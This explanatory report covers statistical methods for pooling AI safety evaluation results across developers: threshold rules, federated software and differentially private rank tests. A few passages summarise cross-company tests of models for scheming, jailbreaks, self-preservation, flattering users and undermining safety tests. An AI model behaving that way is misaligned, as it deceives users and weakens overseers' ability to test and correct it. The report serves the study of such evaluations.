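# Pooling AI safety evaluation results across developers: summary statistics, K-anonymity release rules and what rank tests lose

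## What developers want to compare and why they hold back the raw data

Companies that build large AI models run safety evaluations, which test the models for dangerous or dishonest behaviour before and after release. Each company holds the results for its own models, but many safety questions require results from several companies. A safeguard that works at one company may fail at another, and a failure that each company has seen only a handful of times may be common enough to measure across all of them. Pooling the raw data would be the direct way to find out, but developers can seldom do this because the data contain test questions that lose their value once they leak, material that competitors could use, and text written by private users.

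Medical researchers met a similar problem with patient records. A single hospital often has too few patients for a firm conclusion, and privacy law limits what it may share. Researchers therefore use federated analysis, in which each organisation, called a site, keeps its raw data and releases only summaries for joint statistical analysis. Sites are hospitals in the medical literature and AI developers in this report. The main alternatives are to add random noise to the results, to compute on the raw data inside sealed hardware, or to release item-level scores, which give the item number and score for each test question but not its text.

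Becher, Marcus-Kalish and Steinberg (2023), in *Federated statistical analysis*, measured how much statistical precision sharing summaries instead of raw data loses. They found the loss modest for two basic tasks: comparing two groups and describing how a set of values is spread. Their setting was medical and their data simulated, so applying their results to AI evaluations is an inference.

### What an evaluation record contains

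An evaluation record describes one run of a model on one prompt or task. It lists the prompt, the transcript of what the model did, a score and, if the run comes from real traffic, the user. OpenAI (2025) printed several such records in a report on tests of models from its competitor Anthropic. In one of them, hidden instructions gave the model a password and told it to keep the password secret. The prompt then asked for a poem whose first letters would spell out the password. The transcript contains the model's written reasoning, in which it weighed the conflict between the two instructions, and its reply, a harmless poem about mushrooms. The score records whether the model kept the password secret.

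Developers have reasons to withhold each part, though the reasons differ.

Test prompts take a lot of work to write and are easy to spoil. If a prompt ends up in a later model's training data, the model may learn the right answer without learning the behaviour the prompt was meant to check, and its score would no longer measure that behaviour. Some prompts are also dangerous to publish. For one of its tests, OpenAI used conversations that human red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weak points) had discovered while working with particular models. Publishing a collection of successful attacks would help others repeat them. Tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, may need prompts that describe a real step towards making the weapon, so the prompts themselves can be hazardous.

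Transcripts contain the prompts and can also show a model's reasoning, its tool calls and its hidden instructions, all of which a company may regard as trade secrets. A competitor could also train its own model on them. Companies appear to take these risks seriously. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month that the two published their joint tests, after OpenAI programmers had allegedly used Anthropic's model Claude while building new models. Transcripts can also contain hazardous content, since a model that fails a weapons test has given instructions it should have refused to give. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to withhold transcripts of the worst failures, which are the failures most worth comparing.

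When a developer scores real conversations, the raw data include what users wrote. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and families, and these details could identify them even after their names are removed. Becher and colleagues cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the American Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act as laws that restrict the sharing of patient data. The American law is specific to health care, but the GDPR covers personal data in general, including conversations with a chatbot. Developers have also made their own promises to users about what happens to those conversations.

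The score itself reveals little about any prompt or person, but it may still embarrass the developer, and it can mislead on its own. A score depends on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, settings and grader a developer uses to run and score a model. In one of OpenAI's tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), the Claude models matched OpenAI's o3 only after OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. Someone has to read the transcripts to find such mistakes, so three developers that exchanged only average scores could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the models or the graders.

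### How developers compare results today

Some developers need comparisons to apply their own safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the policies that twelve AI companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Several of these policies measure risk relative to competitors, so a company cannot apply such a policy properly without some knowledge of its competitors' results. However, the policies provide little common basis for comparison. All twelve companies scored below 25% on how well they define the level of risk they will accept, and many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

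The most direct comparison so far took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Its tests covered conflicts between instructions, jailbreaks, false statements and scheming, in which a model deceptively pursues its own aims. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that Anthropic looked for flattery of users, self-preservation, support for human misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, among other things. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use, and both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards to allow the tests. Under this arrangement, the tester needs access to the other company's model but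 can keep its own test set in-house.

OpenAI said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knows its own models far better than the other's. The red-teamers' conversations were attacks developed against specific models, which OpenAI then replayed word for word on others. A model can resist those attacks and still be vulnerable to ones nobody has tried on it. OpenAI noted that its examples targeted its own models, so the Claude models' good results were to be expected. The exercise produced two sets of results from two different sets of tests, and it did not cover unreleased models or real user traffic.

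Some developers already have a standing channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In 2025 the Forum announced an agreement for its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This kind of agreement works well for warnings, where one company finds a new attack and tells the others. But to estimate how often a failure occurs, or whether a safeguard reduces it, developers need counts from every member, including those with nothing alarming to report.

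The same companies are now planning a more ambitious project, an industry standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed it in July 2026, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) describes a body that the leading developers would pay for, with independent experts on its board, which would write assessment protocols and test the most powerful models. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the large American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

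The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. The group is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, added that the companies had first wanted a federal role, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a launch.

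*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a longer account in Chinese by 李, lists the Authority's planned tasks. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its planners had not settled whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. Pooling the developers' own evaluation results is not among the listed tasks, but a body that set a common harness would remove one of the main obstacles to pooling. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a related effort, Appia, which is to write open specifications for assessing AI systems, partly so that one organisation can use evidence from another.

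No AI developer is publicly known to pool its evaluation results with those of other developers under a K-anonymity rule. The method is still a proposal for AI evaluations, based on an analogy with the medical project behind Becher and colleagues' study, whose releases follow such a rule.

### Releasing counts instead of records

A data release is K-anonymous if each record is indistinguishable from at least K−1 others on the attributes that could identify it. One way to achieve this is to make the data coarser. For example, a hospital might report that K of its patients were between 10 and 30 years old instead of giving each patient's exact age. Someone looking for a particular 23-year-old in that release could not tell which of the K patients was that person.

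For tables of counts, the property takes a simpler form called the threshold rule, which requires every released count to be either 0 or at least K. The Medical Informatics Platform of the European Human Brain Project, which runs analyses across many medical institutions, set K at 10 for the tables its members export. Becher and colleagues adopted the same value and also allowed empty cells.

Suppose a developer has scored 240 transcripts for the severity of the model's misconduct, from 0 (none) to 100 (extreme). Half come from runs without a new safeguard and half from runs with it.

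| Table | Severity score | Without safeguard | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before merging | 0–19 | 61 | 78 |
| | 20–39 | 34 | 27 |
| | 40–59 | 14 | 11 |
| | 60–79 | 7 | 4 |
| | 80–100 | 4 | 0 |
| After merging, K = 10 | 0–19 | 61 | 78 |
| | 20–39 | 34 | 27 |
| | 40–100 | 25 | 15 |

The developer cannot release the upper table, because the counts 7, 4 and 4 are too small, though the 0 is allowed. Merging the top two bands gives 11 transcripts without the safeguard, which would be enough, but only 4 with it. The developer therefore has to merge the next band down as well, which makes the table coarser for both groups.

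Merging doesn't change the totals, and the lower table still shows the safeguarded runs shifting towards low scores. It no longer shows that the four most severe transcripts all came from runs without the safeguard, which a safety team would probably have wanted to know first. Becher and colleagues wrote an algorithm that chooses bands to keep them narrow, but no choice of bands can display a group of four when K is 10. The rule also has privacy weaknesses, since an attacker may be able to combine several tables that are each harmless alone.

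### Comparing two groups by rank

To decide whether the safeguard works, an analyst tests whether the difference between the two columns could be due to chance, usually with a t-test. The t-test needs only the mean, standard deviation and number of observations in each group. A site can release all three without exposing anyone, so a federated analysis gives the same t-test result as the pooled raw data would. But the test assumes that the data follow a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, and severity scores are unlikely to do so if most transcripts score near zero and a few score very high.

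The Mann-Whitney test avoids the assumption by using only the order of the values. It tests whether one group tends to have larger values than the other. The test compares every value X in one group with every value Y in the other, and scores each pair +1 if Y is above X, −1 if Y is below X, and 0 if they are equal. The statistic U is the sum of these scores.

Take X = 1, 3, 5 and Y = 2, 4, 6, which make nine pairs:

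| | Y = 2 | Y = 4 | Y = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| X = 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| X = 5 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Six pairs count +1 and three count −1, so U = 6 − 3 = 3. (Many textbooks count only the pairs that Y wins, with a half for each tie, and would give 6 for the same data. The two versions lead to the same test.)

If the two groups come from the same distribution, U is 0 on average, and the test measures how unusual the observed value would then be. With so few values, one can count the possibilities. There are 20 ways to split the numbers 1 to 6 into two groups of three, and 7 of them give a U of 3 or more. Chance alone would produce a lead this large for Y 35% of the time, so these six numbers are no evidence of a difference. This 35% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers commonly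 require a p-value below 5% before they call a difference real.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. Power rises with the size of the difference and the amount of data, and the main reason to pool results is to increase it.

A test gives a yes-or-no result. Developers will also want to know how bad the bad cases are, so they need quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given fraction of the data lies. For example, half of all scores lie below the 0.5 quantile, also called the median, and 98% lie below the 0.98 quantile.

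### Three developers and one safeguard

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical example in which three developers each score transcripts from 0 to 100 for severity of misconduct, with and without the same new safeguard. The largest developer has 698 transcripts in each group, the next 476 and the smallest 326, for a total of 1,500 without the safeguard and 1,500 with it. The group sizes come from a simulation of three medical centres by Becher and colleagues. X stands for the scores without the safeguard and Y for the scores with it, so U falls below zero if the safeguard works.

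If all the scores were in one place, computing U would mean comparing 1,500 × 1,500 = 2,250,000 pairs. Each of the three developers can compare its own X scores with its own Y scores, which covers 698² + 476² + 326² = 820,056 pairs, or about 36% of the total. The remaining 64% pair an X from one developer with a Y from another, so comparing them requires some information from both. The developers can either leave out those pairs and combine three separate tests, or each release a table of counts and compare score bands instead of individual scores.

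The threshold rule is most restrictive at the top of the scale. Suppose that at each developer, 1% of the transcripts without the safeguard score above 90. That is about 7 transcripts at the largest developer, 5 at the next and 3 at the smallest. The combined count of 15 would meet a threshold of 10, but none of the three developers may release its own count.

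## The case for releasing only summaries with no small counts

Statisticians who work on federated analysis accept the loss of some small counts because each organisation keeps control of its raw data. A developer's lawyers could check most tables by looking for numbers between 1 and 9, which takes no statistical training. Each site would need to send only one message. Medical researchers have used systems built on this idea for more than a decade, so the strengths and weaknesses of these systems are fairly well known.

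Some analyses, such as the t-test, give the same result from summaries as from raw data. If each of the three developers releases its number of transcripts, the sum of their severity scores and the sum of the squared scores, anyone can calculate the exact mean and standard deviation of the raw scores. Medians and the Mann-Whitney test depend on the order of the values, which can't be recovered from these sums, so for these the developers can release tables of counts instead, though the tables lose some detail.

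### Sending commands to the data

DataSHIELD is free software, widely used for federated analysis, that medical researchers began developing in 2009. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) explain in *DataSHIELD* how the software lets a researcher analyse data at several organisations without seeing any individual record.

The researcher types a command, and the software sends it to a server at each site. The server checks who the researcher is and which datasets and functions they may use. A filter then rejects any command not on an approved list and any text that could insert other code. If the command passes, the server runs it on the local data and checks the result before sending it back. The researcher's computer combines the results from all the sites.

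The approved list leaves out much of what a statistician would normally use. No command prints the data. Some commands create new variables on the server, such as age groups from exact ages, and return only a confirmation message. Others return tables, averages or fitted models. For a fitted regression model, the server withholds the predictions for individual patients and the errors in those predictions, because adding each prediction to its error would give the original value.

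The server also blocks results based on too few people. By default, it won't return a table if any non-empty cell has fewer than 3 records. The organisation that holds the data can change this minimum, but researchers can only see it. Avraam and colleagues say that the most common minimums worldwide are 5 and 10, but that a site studying a rare disease may need to use 1, which removes the protection. The server also limits regression models, because a model with as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as patients could reproduce every patient's value. By default, it allows only about one parameter for every three patients.

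Each server keeps a permanent log of commands, which only the organisation holding the data can read. If extracting a patient's data takes several commands in an unusual order, the organisation can find that pattern in the log. But a single command that leaks data looks the same as legitimate analysis, so DataSHIELD's programmers have to fix it as soon as anyone discovers the problem. Avraam and colleagues also recommend contracts that forbid users from identifying individuals, and a human check of results before publication.

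DataSHIELD's users are mostly medical researchers, but it is also intended for groups that, much like the AI developers, want to contribute to joint research without handing over data that represent intellectual property or a commercial asset. Such a group can withdraw by disconnecting its server, but if it had sent out a copy of its data, it couldn't be sure of getting it back.

### A minimum of ten

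The Human Brain Project's Medical Informatics Platform also sends the computation to the data. It is now part of EBRAINS, a European research infrastructure for neuroscience. Researchers choose an analysis from a menu on a website, and the platform returns combined results from the hospitals. *Sharing sensitive data in life sciences*, a 2024 review, reported that around 60 European institutions had installed it, with separate networks for dementia, epilepsy, traumatic brain injury, mental health and stroke.

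The platform's minimum of 10 is stricter than DataSHIELD's default of 3. EBRAINS's *Onboarding to the Medical Informatics Platform MIP* describes the threshold as an additional safeguard, since hospitals must anonymise their data before loading them. AI developers would find anonymisation harder, because details anywhere in a conversation can identify its author, so they would depend more on the threshold than hospitals do.

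Pooling still takes legal and practical work when the data stay in place. *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* (Salerno, Melissargos and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of national stroke registries in Austria, Greece, Ireland, Italy and Switzerland that uses the platform. The registries first had to agree on definitions for 945 variables, so that a treatment delay or a severity score meant the same thing in each country. When the team ran its analysis, researchers could query only the Swiss and Greek data, which covered 149,772 patient events. The other three registries had connected their systems but were still waiting for administrative approval. AI developers would have to do similar work to agree on a common harness before anyone could interpret the pooled counts.

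### Building one table from several sites

When several sites contribute to one table, narrow score bands that suit a large site may leave a small site with counts of 3 or 7. Becher and colleagues designed their band-selection algorithm to deal with this problem.

The algorithm starts with the largest site, which sorts its scores and works upwards from the lowest, counting the transcripts in each group. The site closes a band at the first score where one group has at least K transcripts and the other has either none or at least K, then starts the next band. Near the top of the scale, it usually has too few transcripts left to make another band, so it adds them to the last complete one. If only one group has run out, the site can keep making bands from the other group alone, as long as each band holds at least K transcripts.

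Each boundary is still a real transcript's score, and publishing it could reveal something about that transcript. The site therefore replaces each inner boundary with a random point between that score and the next higher one. If a band ends at 55 and the next transcript scored 63, the published boundary might be 58.2. Every transcript stays in its band, so the counts don't change.

This method doesn't work for the two ends of the table, because no value lies beyond them. For a severity score, the site can use the natural limits of 0 and 100. The time a model spends on a task has no natural upper limit, so the site can leave the last band open or extend it by a small buffer. Becher and colleagues make the buffer as wide as the average gap between neighbouring values in that band. If the longest run took 93 minutes and the gaps average 4 minutes, the band ends at 97 minutes.

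The remaining sites then join in order of size. Each compares its data with the table so far. If it has enough transcripts in a band, it runs the same procedure inside that band and splits it. The table doesn't show where in the band the earlier transcripts lie, so the algorithm splits their count by assuming that they follow the new site's pattern. For example, if the table has 27 transcripts in a band and the new site has equal numbers in the two halves, the algorithm puts 13.5 in each half.

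If the new site has a count between 0 and K in a band, it adds the counts from the next bands up, one at a time, until the total reaches K. The algorithm then spreads this total over the same bands in proportion to the counts already in the table. The existing boundaries don't change, so a small site never makes the table coarser for everyone else.

In this invented example, K = 10. Developer A has 50 transcripts in each group and has chosen its bands, which have rounded boundaries. Developer B has 45 in each group and has sorted them into A's bands, but has not yet released anything.

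| Severity score | A, without safeguard | A, with safeguard | B, without safeguard | B, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 12–30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 30–55 | 12 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| 55–100 | 18 | 15 | 8 | 4 |

B has enough transcripts to split the lowest band. The new boundary, based on B's own scores, is 5. B has 10 unsafeguarded and 15 safeguarded transcripts below it, and 10 of each above. The algorithm divides A's counts in the same proportions, putting 5 of A's 10 unsafeguarded transcripts and 9 of its 15 safeguarded ones below the boundary and the rest above.

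All four of B's counts in the top two bands are too small to release. Combining the bands gives 15 transcripts without the safeguard and 10 with it, both large enough to release. A's transcripts are split between these two bands in the ratio 2 to 3 in both groups (12 to 18, and 10 to 15), so the algorithm splits B's 15 into 6 and 9, and its 10 into 4 and 6.

| Severity score | A, without | A, with | B, without | B, with | Both, without | Both, with |
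|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| 5–12 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 12–30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 30–55 | 12 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 14 |
| 55–100 | 18 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 27 | 21 |

The new table contains several numbers below 10, but they do not break the rule. Someone who knows A's counts can use B's 6 and 9 to work out the total of 15, but cannot recover the original 7 and 8. An auditor would have to check the totals before the algorithm spreads them out, which takes a little more work than looking for small numbers in the finished table.

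The drawback is that B's most severe transcripts take on A's pattern. The safeguard cut the number of B's transcripts in the top band by half in the real data, from 8 to 4, but by only a third in the table, from 9 to 6. The combined counts for the top band change less, from 26 and 19 in the real data to 27 and 21 in the table. The distortion could be larger if the two developers' models fail in different ways, and AI models may well differ more than patients at neighbouring hospitals.

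Each site sends its counts only once, which Becher and colleagues call a "one pass" method. The sites have to take turns, since B cannot start until it has A's table, but no site has to keep a server open for repeated queries. A developer's security team would probably prefer this to a live connection.

### How close federated results come to pooled ones

Jégou, Bachot and colleagues (2024), in *Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting*, compared DataSHIELD with an ordinary analysis of pooled data. They randomly split a synthetic version of the records of 315 French breast cancer patients into three databases of 157, 94 and 64 patients, then ran the same analyses on the split data and on the full dataset.

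Most of the simple results matched. Means and standard deviations were identical, and so were the counts once the researchers had found a way around the threshold. Estimates of the share of patients alive without progression after four years differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. Medians were off by more than 5% for 5 of the 25 numerical variables. The federated method averaged the medians from the three sites, giving larger sites more weight, which does not generally produce the median of all the data.

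Salerno and colleagues found the same pattern on a much larger scale. They split 104,679 Swiss stroke admissions between two servers of the Medical Informatics Platform and compared the results with those from the undivided data. Counts and means again agreed. The largest error in a median was 11.8%, for the stroke severity score after 24 hours. This error was small in absolute terms, since the true median was 1 and the federated estimate was 1.12.

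They also used the Mann-Whitney test to compare two groups of patients whose strokes had affected different parts of the brain's blood supply. The federated and pooled tests both found significant differences in age and severity. This is only weak evidence that the two methods agree, because with more than 100,000 patients even a small difference is significant. The size of the difference is a better check. They measured it with the rank-biserial correlation, which divides U by the number of pairs and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. For severity on admission it was −0.21 in the pooled data and −0.20 in the federated analysis, and for age it was −0.11 in both.

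Regression models with several variables worked less well for Jégou and colleagues. In the pooled data, patients with the most advanced tumours had 4.7 times the rate of cancer progression or death of other patients, after adjusting for age and other factors. The federated estimate of this ratio was infinite. The model used only 222 patients, and the 25 who had progressed or died were split 12, 8 and 5 across the three databases. The researchers fitted a separate model at each site and averaged the results. With so few cases, a single site's model can fail completely, for instance if every patient in one category stayed well.

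*Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to avoid this problem by fitting one model to all the sites together. The researcher's computer sends out a first guess at the model's parameters. Each site calculates how the guess should change to fit its own data better and returns that as a short set of numbers. The computer adds up the replies, updates the guess and repeats the process until the guess stops changing. The result is the same as the pooled data would give, but it takes several rounds of messages. One message per site is therefore enough for tables and simple summaries, but not for this kind of regression.

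Tomasoni, Lombardo and Lauria (2024), in *Strengths and limitations of non-disclosive data analysis*, confirmed that joint fitting works. They used five public datasets to predict which breast cancer patients would be free of cancer after five years. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.666 when fitted through DataSHIELD and 0.667 when fitted with full access to the data. However, DataSHIELD had blocked their original 25-term model because it might have revealed individual data, so they had to cut it to 17 terms. The 25-term model, fitted with full access, did about 4% better.

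The smallest of their datasets had 57 patients. DataSHIELD's default setting allows 18 parameters for a dataset of that size, enough for 17 terms and a constant but not for 25 terms. One small site can therefore limit the analysis for everyone. AI developers studying how misconduct depends on the type of task, the tools available and the language of the prompt could run into the same limit if a small company joined.

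The threshold caused even more refusals in Jégou and colleagues' study. Of the 48 categorical variables, 28 had a category with too few patients in at least one database, so DataSHIELD would not return the results. The minimum was only 3, and a minimum of 10 would have blocked at least as many. The study was small, and a developer with thousands of transcripts would have fewer problems with common categories, but the rarest kinds of misconduct would still fall below the threshold.

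The researchers got around the refusals by including every record three times, so that a count of 1 became 3, and then dividing the results by three. This was safe because the patients were synthetic. With real patients it would defeat the rule, and the released table would still look acceptable. An auditor therefore has to check that ten counted records are ten separate records, which requires access to the site's data or trust in the site.

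### Whom the method relies on

Researchers who use DataSHIELD acknowledge that it requires trust. Svennblad and colleagues assume that every site enforces the software's checks correctly, that participants do not collude, and that they are "honest but curious", meaning they follow the rules but may try to learn what they can from whatever they receive. The software gives no formal worst-case guarantee, which would be a mathematical limit on what an attacker could learn by any method. Avraam and colleagues accept that the risk of disclosure can be reduced but never eliminated.

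These gaps are real, since researchers have shown that an authorised user could reconstruct some individual data through a long series of unusual calculations. Svennblad and colleagues know of no such attack on DataSHIELD in practice. They rely on the logs to identify an attacker, and suggest barring that person for a time, or even everyone at the same institution. That is a serious threat to university researchers, whose careers depend on access to data. But the lack of known attacks is only partly reassuring, because a leak through a single command would look like ordinary work in the logs.

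AI developers would have stronger reasons to break the rules than hospitals do. They compete for the same customers, and each could gain from learning where another's model fails. A neutral organisation could reduce this risk by running all the analyses itself and giving the developers only the final results. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might be able to do this.

A neutral analyst would still have to trust the counts it received. A hospital usually has little to gain from leaving patients out of a study, but a developer whose safeguard works badly has a reason to leave out its worst transcripts. The threshold rule does not prevent this, because a table with missing transcripts can still satisfy it. Exclusion from the pool would also be a weaker punishment for a company than for a researcher, because a barred developer would keep anything it had already learned about its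 competitors, and they would lose access to its data.

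## The case for adding noise instead of hiding small counts

The threshold rule keeps small counts out of a table, but it sets no limit on what an attacker can learn by combining several tables or using outside information. Privacy theorists set such a limit by adding random noise to every result before release. A developer with three severe transcripts might then publish a count of 2 or 5 instead of hiding the 3 or merging it into a wider band. Since the noise could easily account for a difference of 1, an attacker could not tell confidently from the count whether a particular transcript was in the data.

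### How noise protects a single record

The formal version of this idea is differential privacy. It compares two datasets, D₁ and D₂, that differ in one person's data. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S].

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. The data holder chooses ε (epsilon), and e is a constant, about 2.718. A smaller ε gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

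Suppose an attacker knows every record except one, and thinks it equally likely that the last record is a severe failure or a harmless run. The definition limits how far any published result can shift that belief:

| ε | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Highest level a 50% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 60 | about 10²⁶ | practically 100% |

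NIST, the American standards institute, published draft guidance on values of ε in December 2023, and Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) completed it as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. According to the draft, an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, but experiments have shown that values near the top of this range do not always protect people.

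The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. To set the scale of the noise, the data holder divides the sensitivity, which is the most that changing one record could move the result, by ε. The standard deviation is about 1.4 times the scale. With this scale, no published number can be more than e^ε times as likely under one dataset as under its neighbour, as the definition requires.

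A count has a sensitivity of 1, meaning that changing one score alters it by at most 1. The threshold rule hides the three developers' counts of transcripts scoring above 90, which are 7, 5 and 3. If the developers released these counts with noise at ε = 1, the noisy total would be 15 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.4. If they released counts for every score band, the noise would have to be twice as large, because changing a score can take 1 from one band and add 1 to another. The total would still be accurate enough to distinguish 15 severe failures from 50.

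### Repeated releases and outside knowledge

*Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an example of how individually harmless facts can be revealing together. An employer sees a regularly updated count of people with cancer and notices that it went up on the day an employee took time off for a medical appointment. Adding noise to the count can hide a single increase of 1, but someone who saw hundreds of noisy versions of the same count could average the noise away.

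Differential privacy accounts for repeated releases by keeping a running total of ε. If each of two releases can change the probability ratio by a factor of at most e^0.1, together they can change it by at most e^0.1 × e^0.1 = e^0.2, so the values of ε add up. Ten releases at 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1, which NIST calls the privacy budget. Once the data holder has used up the budget, it has to stop releasing results from those data.

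K-anonymity has no such running total. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) showed in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* that two K-anonymous releases about overlapping groups of people can reveal an individual's private information when combined. They also explained why differential privacy still protects people when an attacker has outside knowledge. The attacker can start with any beliefs about the data and updates them after seeing the release. If one person's record had been replaced by a default value, the attacker's updated beliefs would have differed by at most e^ε − 1, on a scale from 0 (identical beliefs) to 1 (completely different). This limit is about 0.1 when ε is 0.1. At ε = 1 it is 1.7, which is above the scale's maximum and therefore uninformative, so the table above is a better guide.

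The guarantee doesn't cover facts that would still be visible if any one person's data were removed. If a model leaks passwords in 5% of runs, noise that hides one run will leave the 5% easy to see. Differential privacy could therefore protect the users in a developer's transcripts, but it would do little to keep the developer's overall failure rate secret. Protecting users with many transcripts would take more noise than the examples here use, since they assume one transcript per person.

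### A Mann-Whitney test with noise

Couch, Kazan and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing*, designed a private version of the Mann-Whitney test. Adding noise to the test statistic, U, is easy, but an analyst also needs a p-value. Comparing the noisy U with the usual reference values would give too many false positives, because noise makes extreme values more common.

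Their method treats even the sizes of the two groups as private. It works in four steps:

1. Add Laplace noise to the size of the smaller group, using part of the privacy budget.
2. Subtract a safety margin from this estimate, so that it is almost certainly below the true size. Taking the result away from the total number of records gives a safe upper limit on the size of the larger group, and so on how far one record can move U.
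3. Compute U from the real data and add Laplace noise based on that limit, using the rest of the budget.
4. Generate many artificial datasets in which the two groups do not differ, and put each through the same noisy procedure. The p-value is the fraction of these datasets with a more extreme result than the real one.

The safety margin can fail with probability δ (delta), which Couch and colleagues set at one in a million. NIST advises data holders to avoid guarantees that can fail in this way where possible, because they allow a complete loss of privacy in rare cases.

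In simulations, the false positive rate stayed at or below the intended 5% when the groups were the same size. To measure power, the researchers drew the two groups from normal distributions with means one standard deviation apart, a large difference. At ε = 1, the private test needed about three times as much data as the ordinary test to detect this difference almost every time. Bray, Couch and colleagues (2019) reported in a conference poster with the same title that this took about 160 records. The data needed was roughly proportional to 1/ε, so a privacy guarantee ten times stricter requires about ten times as much data.

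Most of the extra data is needed because the group sizes are hidden. Couch and colleagues found that it was best to use about 65% of the privacy budget on the first step. With 80 records in each group and ε = 1, the safety margin is then about 20 records, and the variance of the noise added to U is nearly twice U's sampling variance. This roughly triples the total variance, which would explain the threefold increase in data. If the group sizes are public, the whole budget can be used for U, and the noise adds only 15% to the variance. Developers decide how many runs to do with and without a safeguard, so they could usually publish these sizes.

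Rank tests also work better with added noise than tests based on averages. One extreme value can move an average by any amount, so a private average needs an assumed limit on the data's values. One record can change only a limited number of comparisons between ranks. Without privacy, tests based on averages have slightly more power when the data are normally distributed, but Couch and colleagues found that rank tests have more power with privacy. For three or more groups, their rank test needed as little as 23% of the data required by a private test of averages. *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?* (2024) still used their Mann-Whitney test as the benchmark for the best known power under differential privacy.

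### What the noise would cost three developers

The cost for the three developers follows from the standard formula for the variance of U. With n transcripts in each group, no ties and no real difference, the variance is n²(2n + 1)/3. Changing one transcript's score can turn n comparisons from −1 to +1, which moves U by 2n. The Laplace noise therefore has a scale of 2n/ε and a variance of 8n²/ε². Dividing the second variance by the first gives the added fraction:

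24 / ((2n + 1)ε²)

(Couch and colleagues count the pairs that one group wins, so their U moves by only n. Its variance is also a quarter as large, and the fraction comes out the same.)

| Transcripts per group | ε | Noise scale | Added variance | Size of a noise-free group with similar power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.8% | 1,488 |
| 1,500 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 80% | 833 |
| 56 | 1 | 112 | 21% | 46 |

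At ε = 1, the noise reduces power about as much as removing 10 or 12 transcripts from each group, whatever the size of the study. This makes little difference with 1,500 transcripts per group, but with 56 it is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the data.

These figures assume that someone computes U from all the transcripts together, which the developers are trying to avoid. If each developer instead computed U from its own transcripts and added noise, the extra variance at ε = 1 would be 1.7% for the largest developer, 2.5% for the next and 3.7% for the smallest. The combined test would lose little to noise, though it would still leave out every comparison between developers. At ε = 0.1, the extra variance would be 100 times as large, and noise would dominate the results from all three.

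Cryptography can let sites compare their data without giving anyone the raw values. Sinh and Ramon (2026) describe such a method in *Accurate, private, secure, federated U-statistics with higher degree*. Each participant splits its value into random-looking pieces and sends them to the participants it is being compared with. The participants compute the comparisons on the pieces, generate the noise jointly, and reveal only the average of the comparisons with the noise added. This average needs no more noise than if a trusted organisation had held all the data.

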